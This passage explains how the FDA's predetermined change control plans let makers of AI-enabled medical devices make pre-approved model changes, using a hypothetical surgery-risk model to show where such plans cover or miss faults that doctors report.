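In the United States, the maker of a medical device already in use normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new application for each.

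In its final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software, issued in December 2024, the FDA asks for three documents. The first describes the specific changes the maker intends, including whether they will apply to every copy of the device or differ between sites. The second is a protocol for managing data, retraining, evaluating performance and releasing updates. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

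A plan for the surgery model could let the maker reduce the influence of age, within stated limits, for certain operations. It would specify the test patients, the number of cases, the largest acceptable drop in performance on other tasks, and the conditions for withdrawing the change. The GP's complaint would then start an investigation, but the maker would run the tests and be responsible for the release.

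This works much better for faults the maker can foresee than for the unexpected ones that make expert feedback valuable. If a GP discovers that the model relies on hair colour, the plan probably won't cover it, and the maker may need a new review before correcting it. The review protects other patients from a mistaken correction, but they remain exposed to the fault while it takes place. In the meantime, the maker could warn doctors about the fault, much like the notes that helped people correct an AI system's known weaknesses.

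The FDA's rules cover only software it regulates as a medical device. A law firm or a bank that lets its specialists correct a general-purpose model would have to decide for itself who can approve a change, and on what evidence.
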